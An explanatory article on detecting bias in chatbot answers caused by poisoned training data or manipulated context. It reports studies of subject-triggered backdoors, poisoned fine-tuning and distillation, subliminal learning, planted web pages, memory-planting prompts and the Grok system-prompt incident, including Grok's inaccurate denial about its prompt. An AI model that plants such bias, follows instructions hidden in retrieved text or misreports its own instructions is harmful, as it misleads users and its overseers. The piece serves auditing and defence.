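# Bias in language model outputs as evidence of poisoned training data or manipulated context

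## What a skewed answer is and what can cause it

Large language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People use these chatbots to compare products, follow the news and read about candidates before an election. When a model keeps favouring one brand, politician or government, someone may have tampered with it, either by planting material in its training data or by secretly adding text to its input. Ordinary data and training can produce the same bias without any tampering. Anyone can collect a model's answers, but outsiders usually cannot inspect the data, training process or added text that caused the bias.

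Suppose a tester writes 40 shopping questions for an assistant built on a language model. The tester asks each question 10 times in fresh conversations, and each time the assistant has to choose among the same four comparable brands, which gives 400 answers. Reading them, the tester gets the impression that Brand A comes up too often. Before considering tampering, the tester has to decide what "comes up" means when the assistant's answers vary, and what standard to use for "too often".

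### One answer is a single draw

A language model generates an answer one word or piece of a word at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and software picks one according to those probabilities. The pick is usually random, so the same question can produce Brand A now and Brand C a minute later. Each question therefore has a probability distribution over answers rather than one fixed answer.

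Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) base their method on this point in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They sent one short request per product category to six commercial models, 40 times each in independent sessions, and used the resulting 1,200 lists to estimate each brand's probability of appearing. Such an estimate is a preference rate, the share of answers on a subject that favour a given option. Brand A's preference rate is the number of answers that choose it, divided by 400.

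A screenshot of a few answers is weak evidence of a skew. If an assistant picks Brand A a quarter of the time, three new conversations will all produce Brand A about once in 64 tries, and a popular assistant has so many users that some will see this by chance.

A preference rate also depends on the questions asked. When Malthouse and colleagues simply asked models for a cordless drill, none of the lists included Craftsman, a large American tool brand. The same models included it in 35.4% of lists when the request described a buyer and a use without naming the brand, and in 81.3% when the request borrowed phrases from the brand's own marketing. The shopping example therefore needs ten repeats to show how answers to one question vary, and forty questions to show whether the pattern holds across the subject.

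### Too often compared with what

A skew is a systematic difference between a model's answers and those of a stated reference, in a consistent direction. In the simplest form:

skew towards Brand A = preference rate for Brand A − rate for Brand A under the reference

An equal share, such as 25% each for four brands, is a fair reference when the products are identical. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) used an equal share to test three models on ten products, one from a real brand and nine from fictional brands, that differed only in name. An even-handed model would have recommended the real brand about 10% of the time, but the three models recommended it in all 670 valid trials. Real brands differ in price and quality, so an assistant that split its recommendations evenly among them would be ignoring the information it had about them.

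Skew can also be measured against the base model, which is the model after the first and longest stage of training, before the developer has turned it into an assistant. If the base model already chose Brand A just as often as the assistant does, the assistant's answers are skewed relative to an equal share but not relative to the base model. This comparison isolates what later training added, so it can't detect problems introduced earlier, including poisoned data.

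Expert judgement is a third reference. If independent product testers prefer Brand A for most of the 40 needs in the questions, a good assistant should show a high preference rate for it too. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) note in *The Popular Get More Popular* that a model's preferences may sometimes reflect real product superiority.

Whether a model's answers look skewed depends on what they are compared with. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which AI shopping agents chose among eight products on a mock store page. Claude Sonnet 4 picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked it about 25% of the time. All three models favoured the Fitbit compared with an equal share of 12.5%, but only Claude Sonnet 4 stood out when the models were compared with one another. Comparing a model with its earlier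 versions is no more reliable, because routine updates can also change its choices. One such update to Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted a substantial part of the market between products.

A tester can also compare a model's answers to matched versions of the same question. Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page, so a fair ranking would have put that page in the same position each time. Its average position was 3.21 under its real brand and 3.65 under an invented one. Product quality cannot explain this gap.

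### Where an answer comes from, and where an outsider can reach in

The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It separates attacks on training from attacks on a finished model in use.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns general patterns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web. An outsider can interfere by publishing text where developers will collect it. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and replace their content.

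The developer then fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller set of chosen material, such as example answers written by people and human ratings of competing answers. Outsiders can influence this material when it comes from a large pool of contributors. A company that fine-tunes another developer's model also takes on whatever the supplier, or an attacker posing as one, has built into it.

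Training leaves behind the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities. From then on an answer depends on the weights and on the context, meaning all the text the model reads before answering. Several parties write parts of it:

- The operator (the company running the assistant) writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precede the user's message and that users usually cannot see. An outsider would normally have to break into the operator's systems to edit it. The operator needs no break-in to favour a brand there.
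- Retrieval fetches web pages or documents and places them in the context. Anyone who can publish or edit a page that the assistant fetches can put words in front of the model.
- Memory carries stored facts and preferences from one conversation into later ones. An outsider can try to plant an entry.
- The conversation itself includes whatever the user pastes in, which may be someone else's text.

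Planted text can work as an instruction because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Legitimate businesses already try to exploit this. In 60 days of email traffic, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, that told the user's assistant to store the company in its memory as a trusted source, or something similar. Microsoft counted attempts and reported that their effect varied between assistants and over time. A planted memory would persist into new conversations, so all ten repeats of the shopping test from one account would carry it.

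Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. It can create a backdoor, which is a trained-in behaviour that appears only when the input meets a particular condition, called the trigger. A trigger may be an odd phrase or a whole subject, such as a named company. Poisoning can also shift a model's answers whatever the input, without creating a backdoor. Context manipulation means changing the text in the context to steer the answers without changing the weights, so the effect ends once that text is removed.

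The same published page can serve both kinds of attack. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* recounts a Guardian report from August 2026 about a website in the name of a purported American think tank with Israeli funding. The site published more than half a million words in nine days as part of an effort to prime chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. Such a page manipulates an assistant's context when the assistant fetches it to answer a question. It can also poison training data if a developer collects it, and the trained model's answers will then lack the citation that might have revealed the source.

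### Three explanations for Brand A

If Brand A comes up more often than it should, there are three possible explanations. Somebody may have poisoned the training data, for instance with fine-tuning examples that praise Brand A. Somebody may have manipulated the context through the system prompt, the pages the assistant fetches, or its memory. Or the assistant may have picked up the preference from ordinary training or sources, because people write about Brand A more often or more favorably.

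Suspicious readers tend to give too little weight to ordinary causes of skewed answers. Monaco and colleagues put 80 recommendation questions to three commercial engines without planting any content. Brands in the top fifth for popularity still appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, and popularity mattered about as much with web search off as with it on. Ordinary skews don't always favour famous brands, however, so a tilt towards an obscure one isn't by itself evidence of tampering. Malthouse and colleagues found only a loose link between how readily consumers think of a brand and how prominently models recommend it. Disney Cruise Line was almost absent from the cruise lists, while Viking, which consumers think of much less readily, did well.

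More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, a well-known brand can benefit from its fame and also plant memories. Poisoned data differs from ordinary data in the intentions behind it, which the text itself may not reveal. The Alan Turing Institute's *Data Poisoning Detection*, a guide to the technique, lists as one limitation the difficulty of telling poisoned examples from legitimate but unusual ones.

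### Four questions, in order

An investigator who starts from the 400 answers has four questions to settle.

1. Did the tester measure the skew properly? In the mock store that Allouah and colleagues built, GPT-4.1 strongly favoured products in the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two. If the tester always listed Brand A first, the result may be about the list.
2. Is the skew more than chance? Even a perfectly even-handed assistant would rarely split 400 answers into four exact hundreds.
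3. Is it specific to a subject or a beneficiary? The beneficiary is the person, firm or state that a hidden bias favours. An assistant that leans towards whichever brand is best known has a general habit. One that leans towards Brand A alone, or only when the question concerns one kind of product, calls for a narrower explanation.
4. What caused it?

Shuffling the brand names first can save a needless search through the training data, because the skew may disappear. It can also prevent a mistaken accusation of tampering, which would be hard to take back.

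### Who is asking, and what they can see

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical case similar to the shopping one, in which a financial firm's assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The possible causes include a poisoned fine-tuning set, a corrupted entry in the retrieval store, injected instructions and a model update. The model's provider can test for a link to the fine-tuning data. The firm can check its logs, prompts and retrieval store but cannot inspect the model itself. An outside regulator has only the outputs, so its conclusion is less certain.

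Black-box access means seeing only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box access lets an investigator inspect its weights and internal activity. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count training data as part of white-box access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box", with logs and source code. The separation is useful here because an investigator can have a model's weights without the training data, and so be unable to search that data for poisoned examples. "Grey-box" is used even more loosely and can mean access to a deploying firm's logs and prompts, or a partial view of the model's internals.

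| Who asks | What they can usually see | What they usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Weights, internal activity, training data, earlier versions | Text that another company's product adds to the context |
| Company deploying the model | System prompt, retrieval store, logs of what the model read and answered | Training data, and the weights unless the developer has released them |
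| Outside auditor | Inputs and outputs, plus whatever the developer or operator agrees to share | Anything they decline to share |
| Journalist | Inputs and outputs, cited pages, the memory of their own account | Weights, training data and, in most cases, the system prompt |

Real cases don't always fit the table. Some developers release their weights, so a journalist with technical help can examine the model itself, though not the prompt a particular shop has added. Outside auditors often get only black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that even this is at the developer's discretion. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that nobody has a complete view, because internal teams have the deepest technical access but outside researchers and users often come across behaviour that never arose in controlled tests.

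A patient journalist can measure a skew, test it against chance and compare it across subjects using only questions and the model's answers. Establishing the cause generally takes more than that. Backdoors are especially hard to detect from outside, because a tester who never happens on the trigger sees only normal answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting them.

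## How poisoned training data skews a model's answers

Suppose the shopping assistant prefers Brand A because someone added a few dozen examples to its fine-tuning data before release. Each example pairs an ordinary shopping question with an answer that recommends Brand A. None contains an instruction or a strange phrase, and a reviewer could think any one of them came from a contributor who likes the brand.

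### How examples change probabilities

Fine-tuning works through each example answer one word at a time. At each position the training software looks up the probability that the model gives to the word in the example, and charges a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of that probability. The penalties add up to the loss for the answer:

loss = −log p(first word) − log p(second word) − …

Each probability depends on the question and the words before it. If the model gives Brand A a probability of 0.25 where the example names it, the penalty is 1.39; at 0.5, it would be 0.69. The software adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, which makes Brand A more probable after that question. The probabilities at any one position sum to one, so the combined probability of the other possible words falls by the same amount.

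One example changes the weights very little, and a clean example that recommends Brand C can reverse the change. Dozens of examples that all favour Brand A add up, unless the rest of the data contains enough contrary answers on the same subject to offset them. The writer's motive doesn't affect the weight updates, so one-sided material that nobody planted to bias a model, such as state media in training corpora, can shift it in the same way.

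The change can stay confined to one subject because the probabilities the model assigns depend on the question. If the poisoned examples are all about cordless drills, they train the model to praise Brand A only in answers to questions about drills. The same dataset contains thousands of clean examples with ordinary answers to other questions, and extending the change to those answers would raise the loss on the clean examples.

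### Virtual Prompt Injection

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov showed in 2022 that trigger words could make language models produce biased text. In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) poisoned models trained to follow instructions, using a whole subject as the trigger. For example, a model poisoned this way answers questions about Joe Biden as though the user had added "Describe Joe Biden negatively", although the context contains no such text.

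Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, a small assistant built on Meta's Llama model, on about 52,000 examples and then asked it 200 open-ended questions about Biden. With clean data, none of the answers was negative. With 26 slanted examples, 26% of the answers were negative, and with 52, or 0.1% of the total, 40% were. The effect levelled off at about 520 slanted examples. They attribute the plateau to the questions, some of which ask for a plain fact or for Biden's achievements and leave little room for criticism.

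Very little of the bias spread to other subjects. In the model trained with 520 slanted examples, negative answers about Biden rose by 44.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points for Kamala Harris and 0.5 for Donald Trump. In a second model, poisoned against OpenAI, negative answers rose by 66 points for OpenAI and 5.3 for DeepMind, the most similar to OpenAI of the nine comparison subjects.

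Clean text on the same subject weakens the effect. When Yan and colleagues mixed in twice as many fair examples about Biden as slanted ones, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13%. They suspect that text about a subject in the pretraining data has a similar effect. Abortion, which people have debated for decades, was the hardest of their three subjects to shift, and OpenAI, then a fairly new name, was the easiest. If they are right, a new brand or a little-known candidate is an easier target than a famous one.

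Asking a poisoned model to answer accurately and without bias does not fully remove the bias. The request had almost no effect on the slanted opinions of the small models. It worked better on a poisoned version of GPT-3.5, cutting negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, but a clean version gave negative answers only 0.5% of the time.

### What an observer would see

Poisoning can also bias a model's answers across unrelated subjects. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 examples, of which 50, spread over many kinds of task, contained an advertisement for a fictional company called Gibble. The model then advertised Gibble in 69.2% of its answers on those kinds of task and in 5.6% of its answers on kinds of task absent from its training data. When asked to find two numbers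 that add up to 53, it gave the right pair and then recommended Gibble Sheets. A few dozen varied questions would probably reveal this kind of bias, because the same beneficiary would turn up in answers to unrelated questions.

A word-triggered bias is different because it appears only when the prompt contains a particular word. Researchers have tested everyday words such as "honestly", "truck" and "btw" as triggers. Across many users, such a bias would look like an occasional lapse that nobody else could reproduce, because two people asking nearly the same question would get different answers if only one of them used the word.

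A subject-triggered bias slants a model's answers about one subject, however the user phrases the question, and leaves answers about other subjects looking normal. Ordinary users can trigger it unknowingly, which makes it more useful for propaganda or advertising than one that requires a secret word. It is also easier to measure if the tester asks about the right subject. A later section covers the harder problem of auditing a model without knowing the subject.

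The trigger may even be the dialect a person writes in. Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned small Llama models on examples that paired questions in African American Vernacular English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, with responses built on racial stereotypes. They then asked the models the same questions in the dialect and in standard English, and scored the answers with an automatic toxicity detector. After fine-tuning on 200 such examples among 15,000 clean ones, the smaller model, with one billion parameters (adjustable weights), scored 66.1 on dialect questions and 7.4 on standard English ones. Before poisoning, the scores were 0.6 and 0.3, so testing only in standard English would have missed most of the increase.

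The larger model, with three billion parameters, scored higher on dialect questions even before poisoning, at 5.3 against 0.8, so a gap between dialects is not by itself a sign of tampering. Its dialect score also didn't rise steadily with the number of poisoned examples. It was 16.6 with 50 examples but 2.4 with 200 in the same dataset, which was below its starting score. The study supports the claim that a dialect can act as a trigger, but it doesn't reliably show how many poisoned examples an attacker would need.

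### Why negative bias is easier to instil

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of poisoned opinions so far, with more than 1,000 evaluations. It assumes that the attacker is the company that builds the model. This attacker is stronger than the one Yan and colleagues assumed, because it can fill as much of the fine-tuning data as it likes with slanted examples. The researchers used three subjects (abortion, Biden and OpenAI), compared word triggers with subject triggers, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 5% to 100%. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, rated how negative each answer was, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

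The clean model scored 0.13, where higher scores are more negative. Attempts to make it more positive got no lower than 0.10, and some made it more negative. Attempts to make it more negative reached 0.61, but a developer would notice the damage to that model. Its score on a standard multiple-choice exam fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is worse than guessing among four options. Virtual Prompt Injection reached 0.53 with no loss on the exam, so a strong and well-hidden negative bias is still possible. Subject triggers generally produced more negativity than word triggers.

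Das and colleagues offer two reasons for the imbalance. The clean model was already positive, so it had little room to become more positive. The negative training texts were also more probable under the original model than the positive ones, which made them easier to learn. The rating scale probably contributed too. Zero stood for any answer without negativity, so adding praise to a polite answer might barely change its score. All the experiments used Llama 2 models and a single judge, so the exact numbers may not hold with other models or judges.

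The earlier results from Yan and colleagues, who counted positive and negative answers separately, suggest that room to move matters more than direction:

| Subject | Negative answers: clean model → model poisoned to be negative | Positive answers: clean model → model poisoned to be positive |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0% → 44.5% | 82.5% → 93% |
| OpenAI | 6% → 72% | 82% → 97% |
| Abortion | 10% → 32% | 35.5% → 73% |

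Abortion is the exception. The clean model was seldom positive about it, and positive poisoning moved the answers further than negative poisoning did.

A warm tone is therefore poor evidence of tampering, because clean models are warm about most things. A strongly hostile tone towards a subject that comparable models treat kindly is more suspicious. Promotion may still be easy to plant, despite the weak effect on tone. In the Gibble experiment, the poisoned model's many advertisements stood out at once because the clean model never mentioned the company. The tester will learn more by counting how often the assistant recommends Brand A than by rating how enthusiastically it does so.

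Positive poison may also be harder to filter out. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the training examples and discarded the low-scoring ones. Anti-Biden examples fell from 1% of the data to 0.15%, while pro-Biden examples still made up 1.14% of what was left. The filter removed more than four-fifths of the dataset.

### From one model to the next

Developers often train a small "student" model on the answers of a larger "teacher" model, a process called distillation. The student can pick up a bias from the teacher even if the student's developer never handled a poisoned example.

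In their second experiment, Chaudhari and colleagues confined the Gibble advertisements to a single task, summarising product reviews. They poisoned 25 of the teacher's 10,000 examples, or 0.25%. The teacher then advertised Gibble in 69.4% of its product review summaries, and the student in 76.9%. Neither model advertised it on any other task the researchers tried, including closely related ones such as summarising film reviews. Both did about as well as clean models on general exam questions, so they would have passed a routine quality check.

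The rise from teacher to student is small next to the variation between runs, but the researchers also found a rise in other pairs of models, including pairs from different developers. This is possibly because the student's training data contains far more advertisements than the teacher's did. The student was trained on 500 of the teacher's answers for each task, so at a rate of 69.4%, nearly 350 of the review summaries would mention Gibble.

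A bias also passed from teacher to student when it had no fixed wording to search for. In one test, the researchers poisoned the teacher model so that it would set its poems for children in the United States. When the title gave no hint of a place, clean models chose a US setting less than 1% of the time, the poisoned teacher 76% of the time, and its student 89% of the time.

Chaudhari and colleagues ran several automatic bias detectors on the poisoned training answers, which they had already refined to look neutral. A toxicity detector flagged none of the answers, clean or poisoned. A test for hurtful stereotypes scored the two sets almost equally, at 0.006 and 0.008. A language model asked to look for any kind of bias gave the poisoned answers the same low scores as the clean ones.

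The sentiment detector classed 61.4% of the clean answers as negative, presumably because they summarised complaints about products, but only 32.9% of the poisoned ones. The poisoning had made the answers look more balanced, so a detector searching for strong sentiment had nothing to flag. A comparison with clean answers to the same questions would have shown the difference. The researchers did not run these detectors on the finished models' answers, but the detectors would probably have done no better there, since those answers imitate the training examples.

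Abbas and colleagues had a similar problem with the dialect experiment. In some conditions the toxicity detector gave low scores to answers in which GPT-4o, used as a judge, found racial stereotypes, since an answer can be slanted even when its wording is polite.

Distillation also makes it harder to choose a reference model. If the suspect assistant and the reference model learned from the same teacher, they may share the bias, and comparing them will not reveal it.

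### Would 250 documents be enough?

The experiments described so far all concern fine-tuning, where datasets are small. Pretraining uses vastly more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) challenged researchers' long-held assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but about 250 were enough to plant a backdoor in every model, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

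Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model produce random text when a particular trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. In further experiments, a trigger made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. None of the experiments planted an opinion or a preference. They also leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents, and whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

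There is good reason to doubt that the number carries over to opinions. An unusual trigger phrase hardly occurs in clean text, so the rest of the data does not counteract what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. Biden or a well-known brand appears in a lot of clean text, so the dilution that Yan and colleagues measured should work against the attacker.

Planted text can also shift which of two entities a model prefers. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured this shift in small models trained on text that included planted public comments favouring one entity. A model with 65 million parameters preferred that entity 55.3% of the time without the comments, 58.3% when they made up 0.001% of the text, 64.8% at 0.01% and 73.9% at 0.1%. The smallest share, which raised the preference by only three points, is still about six times the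 share that 250 documents made up of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data. Training the model to follow instructions then cut the gain at the highest share from 18.6 points to 7.4, while more than half of the smaller gains at the two lower shares remained. Larger models kept proportionally less of the effect, under 15% at 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters.

Factual answers seem even harder to change. *Layer of Truth* (2025) continued the pretraining of existing models on text, some of which contradicted facts they had already learned. When a tenth of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time, and when half was false, 27–33%. The answers stayed the same for long stretches, then changed abruptly.

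The poison in these two studies was set as a share of the training text, so the results don't rule out that some fixed number of documents would also shift an opinion in a large model. For now, the figure of 250 documents applies only to behaviours tied to a rare trigger and shouldn't be cited as the number needed to shift a model's opinion. The evidence that a few dozen examples can change opinions comes from fine-tuning.

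### Preferences in data that never mentions them

An investigator who searches the training data for Brand A could find nothing if the model acquired its bias through subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answered with cats, although its training data had never mentioned them.

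The likely explanation is that an instruction to love cats slightly changes a model's probabilities for everything it writes, including numbers. Learning to reproduce those numbers then moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student picks up the preference too. If so, the preference is spread across thousands of numbers as a faint statistical pattern. A person reading the data sees only numbers, a keyword search finds no match, and a bias detector finds no opinion to score. Knowing which model generated the data, and under what instructions, would help more than reading it. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), random numbers and gibberish carried a preference for cats better than answers to medical questions did.

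Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the original method, which instructs the teacher model to have a preference, had a meaningful effect in only one of four models. That method failed altogether for a more complex opinion, that AI is superior to humans, but the paper also develops a stronger one.

The effect also depends on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that it is usually absent when fine-tuning can change all of a model's weights. It can be strong under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common and less compute-intensive method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably with OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI does not publish the details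 of how that service trains models.

Subliminal learning is a reason not to rule out bias in a model just because its training data looks clean, particularly if another model wrote that data. It is a much weaker reason to suspect a political slant, since the best evidence concerns simple preferences such as a favourite animal.

### The pattern to test for

Subject-triggered poisoning makes a prediction that a tester can check from answers alone. The suspect model should differ from its reference on the target subject and hardly at all on similar subjects:

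specificity = (suspect rate − reference rate on the subject) − (the average of the same difference on similar subjects)

For the model that Yan and colleagues poisoned against Biden, the first difference is 44.5 points and the average over their nine comparison subjects is 0.3, so the specificity is about 44 points.

For the shopping assistant, the tester would compare Brand A's preference rate with the reference for drills, and then do the same for similar products that Brand A also makes. If poisoned examples about drills caused the skew, three things should hold:

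1. The excess for Brand A is large for drills and close to zero for the other products.
2. It persists when the tester rewords the questions.
3. It persists in a fresh conversation with no system prompt, fetched pages or stored memory, because the bias is in the weights.

If a skew disappears when the tester empties the context, poisoned weights alone did not cause it. If Brand A gains equally across all its products, poisoning confined to drills does not explain the skew, but poisoned examples that praised the brand more widely might. The test cannot detect poisoning triggered by a word that none of the questions contains.

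## How manipulated context skews a model's answers

Suppose instead that nobody tampered with the shopping assistant's training data, and that Brand A's lead comes from text the assistant reads before it answers. If the assistant fetches a web page that calls Brand A the best cordless drill, it may give Brand A a probability of 0.65 instead of 0.25, even though its weights haven't changed. If the next user's context doesn't contain the page, the probability is 0.25 again.

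Who can add such text, and how many people it reaches, depends on where in the context it goes.

| Where the text goes | Who can put it there | Who gets skewed answers | How fast the skew comes and goes | What trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator, its staff, or someone who breaks into its systems | Potentially every user of that product | Almost at once, in both directions | The operator's change records, which users rarely see |
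| Retrieved page or document | Anyone who can publish or edit something the assistant fetches | Users whose questions lead the assistant to it | Within a day in the fastest known case; it can outlast the original page | The page itself and often a citation |
| Instruction hidden in content | Anyone who can add text to a page, email or file | Users whose assistant reads that item | At once; it normally ends with the conversation | The wording, in the item that carried it |
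| Stored memory | Anyone who gets a user to click a link or open a doctored item | One account at a time | From the next conversation until somebody deletes the entry | An entry in the account's memory settings |

### The Grok incident

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions in public on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide", the conspiracy theory that white South Africans are victims of genocide, in replies to people who had asked about something else. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that one user who wanted to confirm the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got an explanation of the theory and of a controversial anti-apartheid song. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that the same thing happened to a baseball podcast that asked about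 another player's statistics.

The reply about Scherzer called the claim "highly debated" and then set out what its supporters say. A tester who scored that reply for opinion might have rated it fairly balanced. The skew was in how often the subject came up, since answers about baseball should almost never mention it.

The off-topic replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, then posted an explanation late on Thursday. It said that an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of the Grok bot on X, made at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, had directed the bot to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process for prompts. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI said it had reversed the change and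 would add checks on employees' edits. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

The public evidence for the cause is therefore xAI's own statement, which is consistent with how the model behaved. A system prompt precedes every conversation, so an instruction in it can affect the answer to any question, and editing the prompt can start or stop a behaviour within hours. But a developer can also release an updated model and withdraw it the same day, and the model that advertised the fictional company Gibble showed that poisoned weights can put unrelated material into answers too. Only the operator's records could confirm the cause. xAI had some reason to give an account that favoured itself, since calling the change "unauthorized" blames an unnamed employee, but it also had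 to admit that its review process had failed.

Questioning Grok did not reveal the instruction. Its reply to CNBC denied that anyone had programmed it to promote ideas such as white genocide, eWeek reports. If CNBC asked after xAI had reversed the change, the instruction was no longer in Grok's context, so its answer could not draw on it. But a model's description of its own prompt can be false even while the instruction is still in place.

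xAI had also blamed an unauthorized prompt change for biased political answers in February 2025, as The Decoder (2025) points out. The company has since published Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders can now read the official text, although a change that an employee makes behind the company's back might never reach the published copy. Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust at around this time, and when The Decoder reported on it, xAI had not said whether the May change was responsible. Without that information, an outsider could not assign the remark to the prompt, the weights or anything else.

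A more careful edit would have been much harder to notice. An instruction to recommend Brand A whenever a customer asks about drills would, like subject-triggered poisoning, affect only answers on that subject. Grok's replies were also public, so people could see that others were getting the same odd answers, which users of a private chatbot could not easily have seen.

### Pages written for chatbots

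In 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tested how little it takes to change an answer through retrieval. On his personal website, which gets little traffic, he published an article called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It described an invented contest in South Dakota and ranked Germain first, ahead of fictional reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part. Within 24 hours ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking as fact, he says in the Scientific American interview *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He had also written an article about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When the host searched Google for that subject during the interview, the AI Overview (the generated summary above the search results) described officers Germain had made up.

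Developers don't retrain large models overnight, so an answer that repeats yesterday's article almost certainly came through retrieval. Germain's experiment is weaker evidence about how easily someone could promote a drill, because there were no other articles about hot-dog eating among technology journalists to compete with his, and he gives no success rate over repeated questions.

Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title from Germain by publishing an article that named her the winner of a later contest in Paris, but the chatbot still gave it to him. He thinks the main reason is that his claim had by then spread to other pages, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim while explaining that it was false. If he is right, a correction can strengthen the skew, and deleting the original page may not end it.

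Two separate things have to happen before a planted page skews an answer: the assistant has to fetch the page, and the page has to change what the assistant recommends. For a single question,

skew = f × (r₁ − r₀)

where f is the share of conversations in which the assistant fetches the page, r₁ is the preference rate when it has fetched the page, and r₀ is the rate when it hasn't. If the assistant fetches a page about Brand A half the time, and the page raises the preference rate from 25% to 65%, the skew is 20 points. In Germain's experiment r₀ was effectively zero, because nobody would have named him a hot-dog champion otherwise. Brand A's competitors have reviews and fans of their own, which should make the planted page both harder to find and less persuasive.

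Two news organisations measured something close to f before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests of how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence their answers about the election. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Anthropic's Claude at first used established voter guides run by nonprofits but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests, so an audit of Claude in the first round alone would have missed the change.

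The other tests concern a network of 37 websites, identified by the security firm VisionHeight, that mostly promotes Democrats. Ten of the sites pose as local news outlets, and each promotes one candidate in a competitive race for the House of Representatives. For NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026), reporters asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about those ten races, once each. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, including 17 that cited one of the supposed news outlets. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven of the questions. When the reporters asked ChatGPT about five city council candidates in Michigan, it cited one of the network's sites every time. Few outlets cover city council races, which may explain why ChatGPT cited the network more often for them.

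These citation rates don't show how much the sites changed the answers. ChatGPT often cited the network alongside the candidates' own websites or Ballotpedia, an online guide to elections, and might have written much the same without it. One answer suggests that the sites had an effect. Asked which candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability, ChatGPT wrote at the top of its answer that the Democrat Sean McCann had the most detailed published plan. It linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon, whose 16 published stories were all about McCann.

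NPR found that the network's articles support their claims with links to voting records and mainstream reporting, but seldom mention opponents, and usually only briefly when they do. An assistant that relies on these articles can give a one-sided answer made entirely of accurate statements, so checking each sentence might not reveal a problem.

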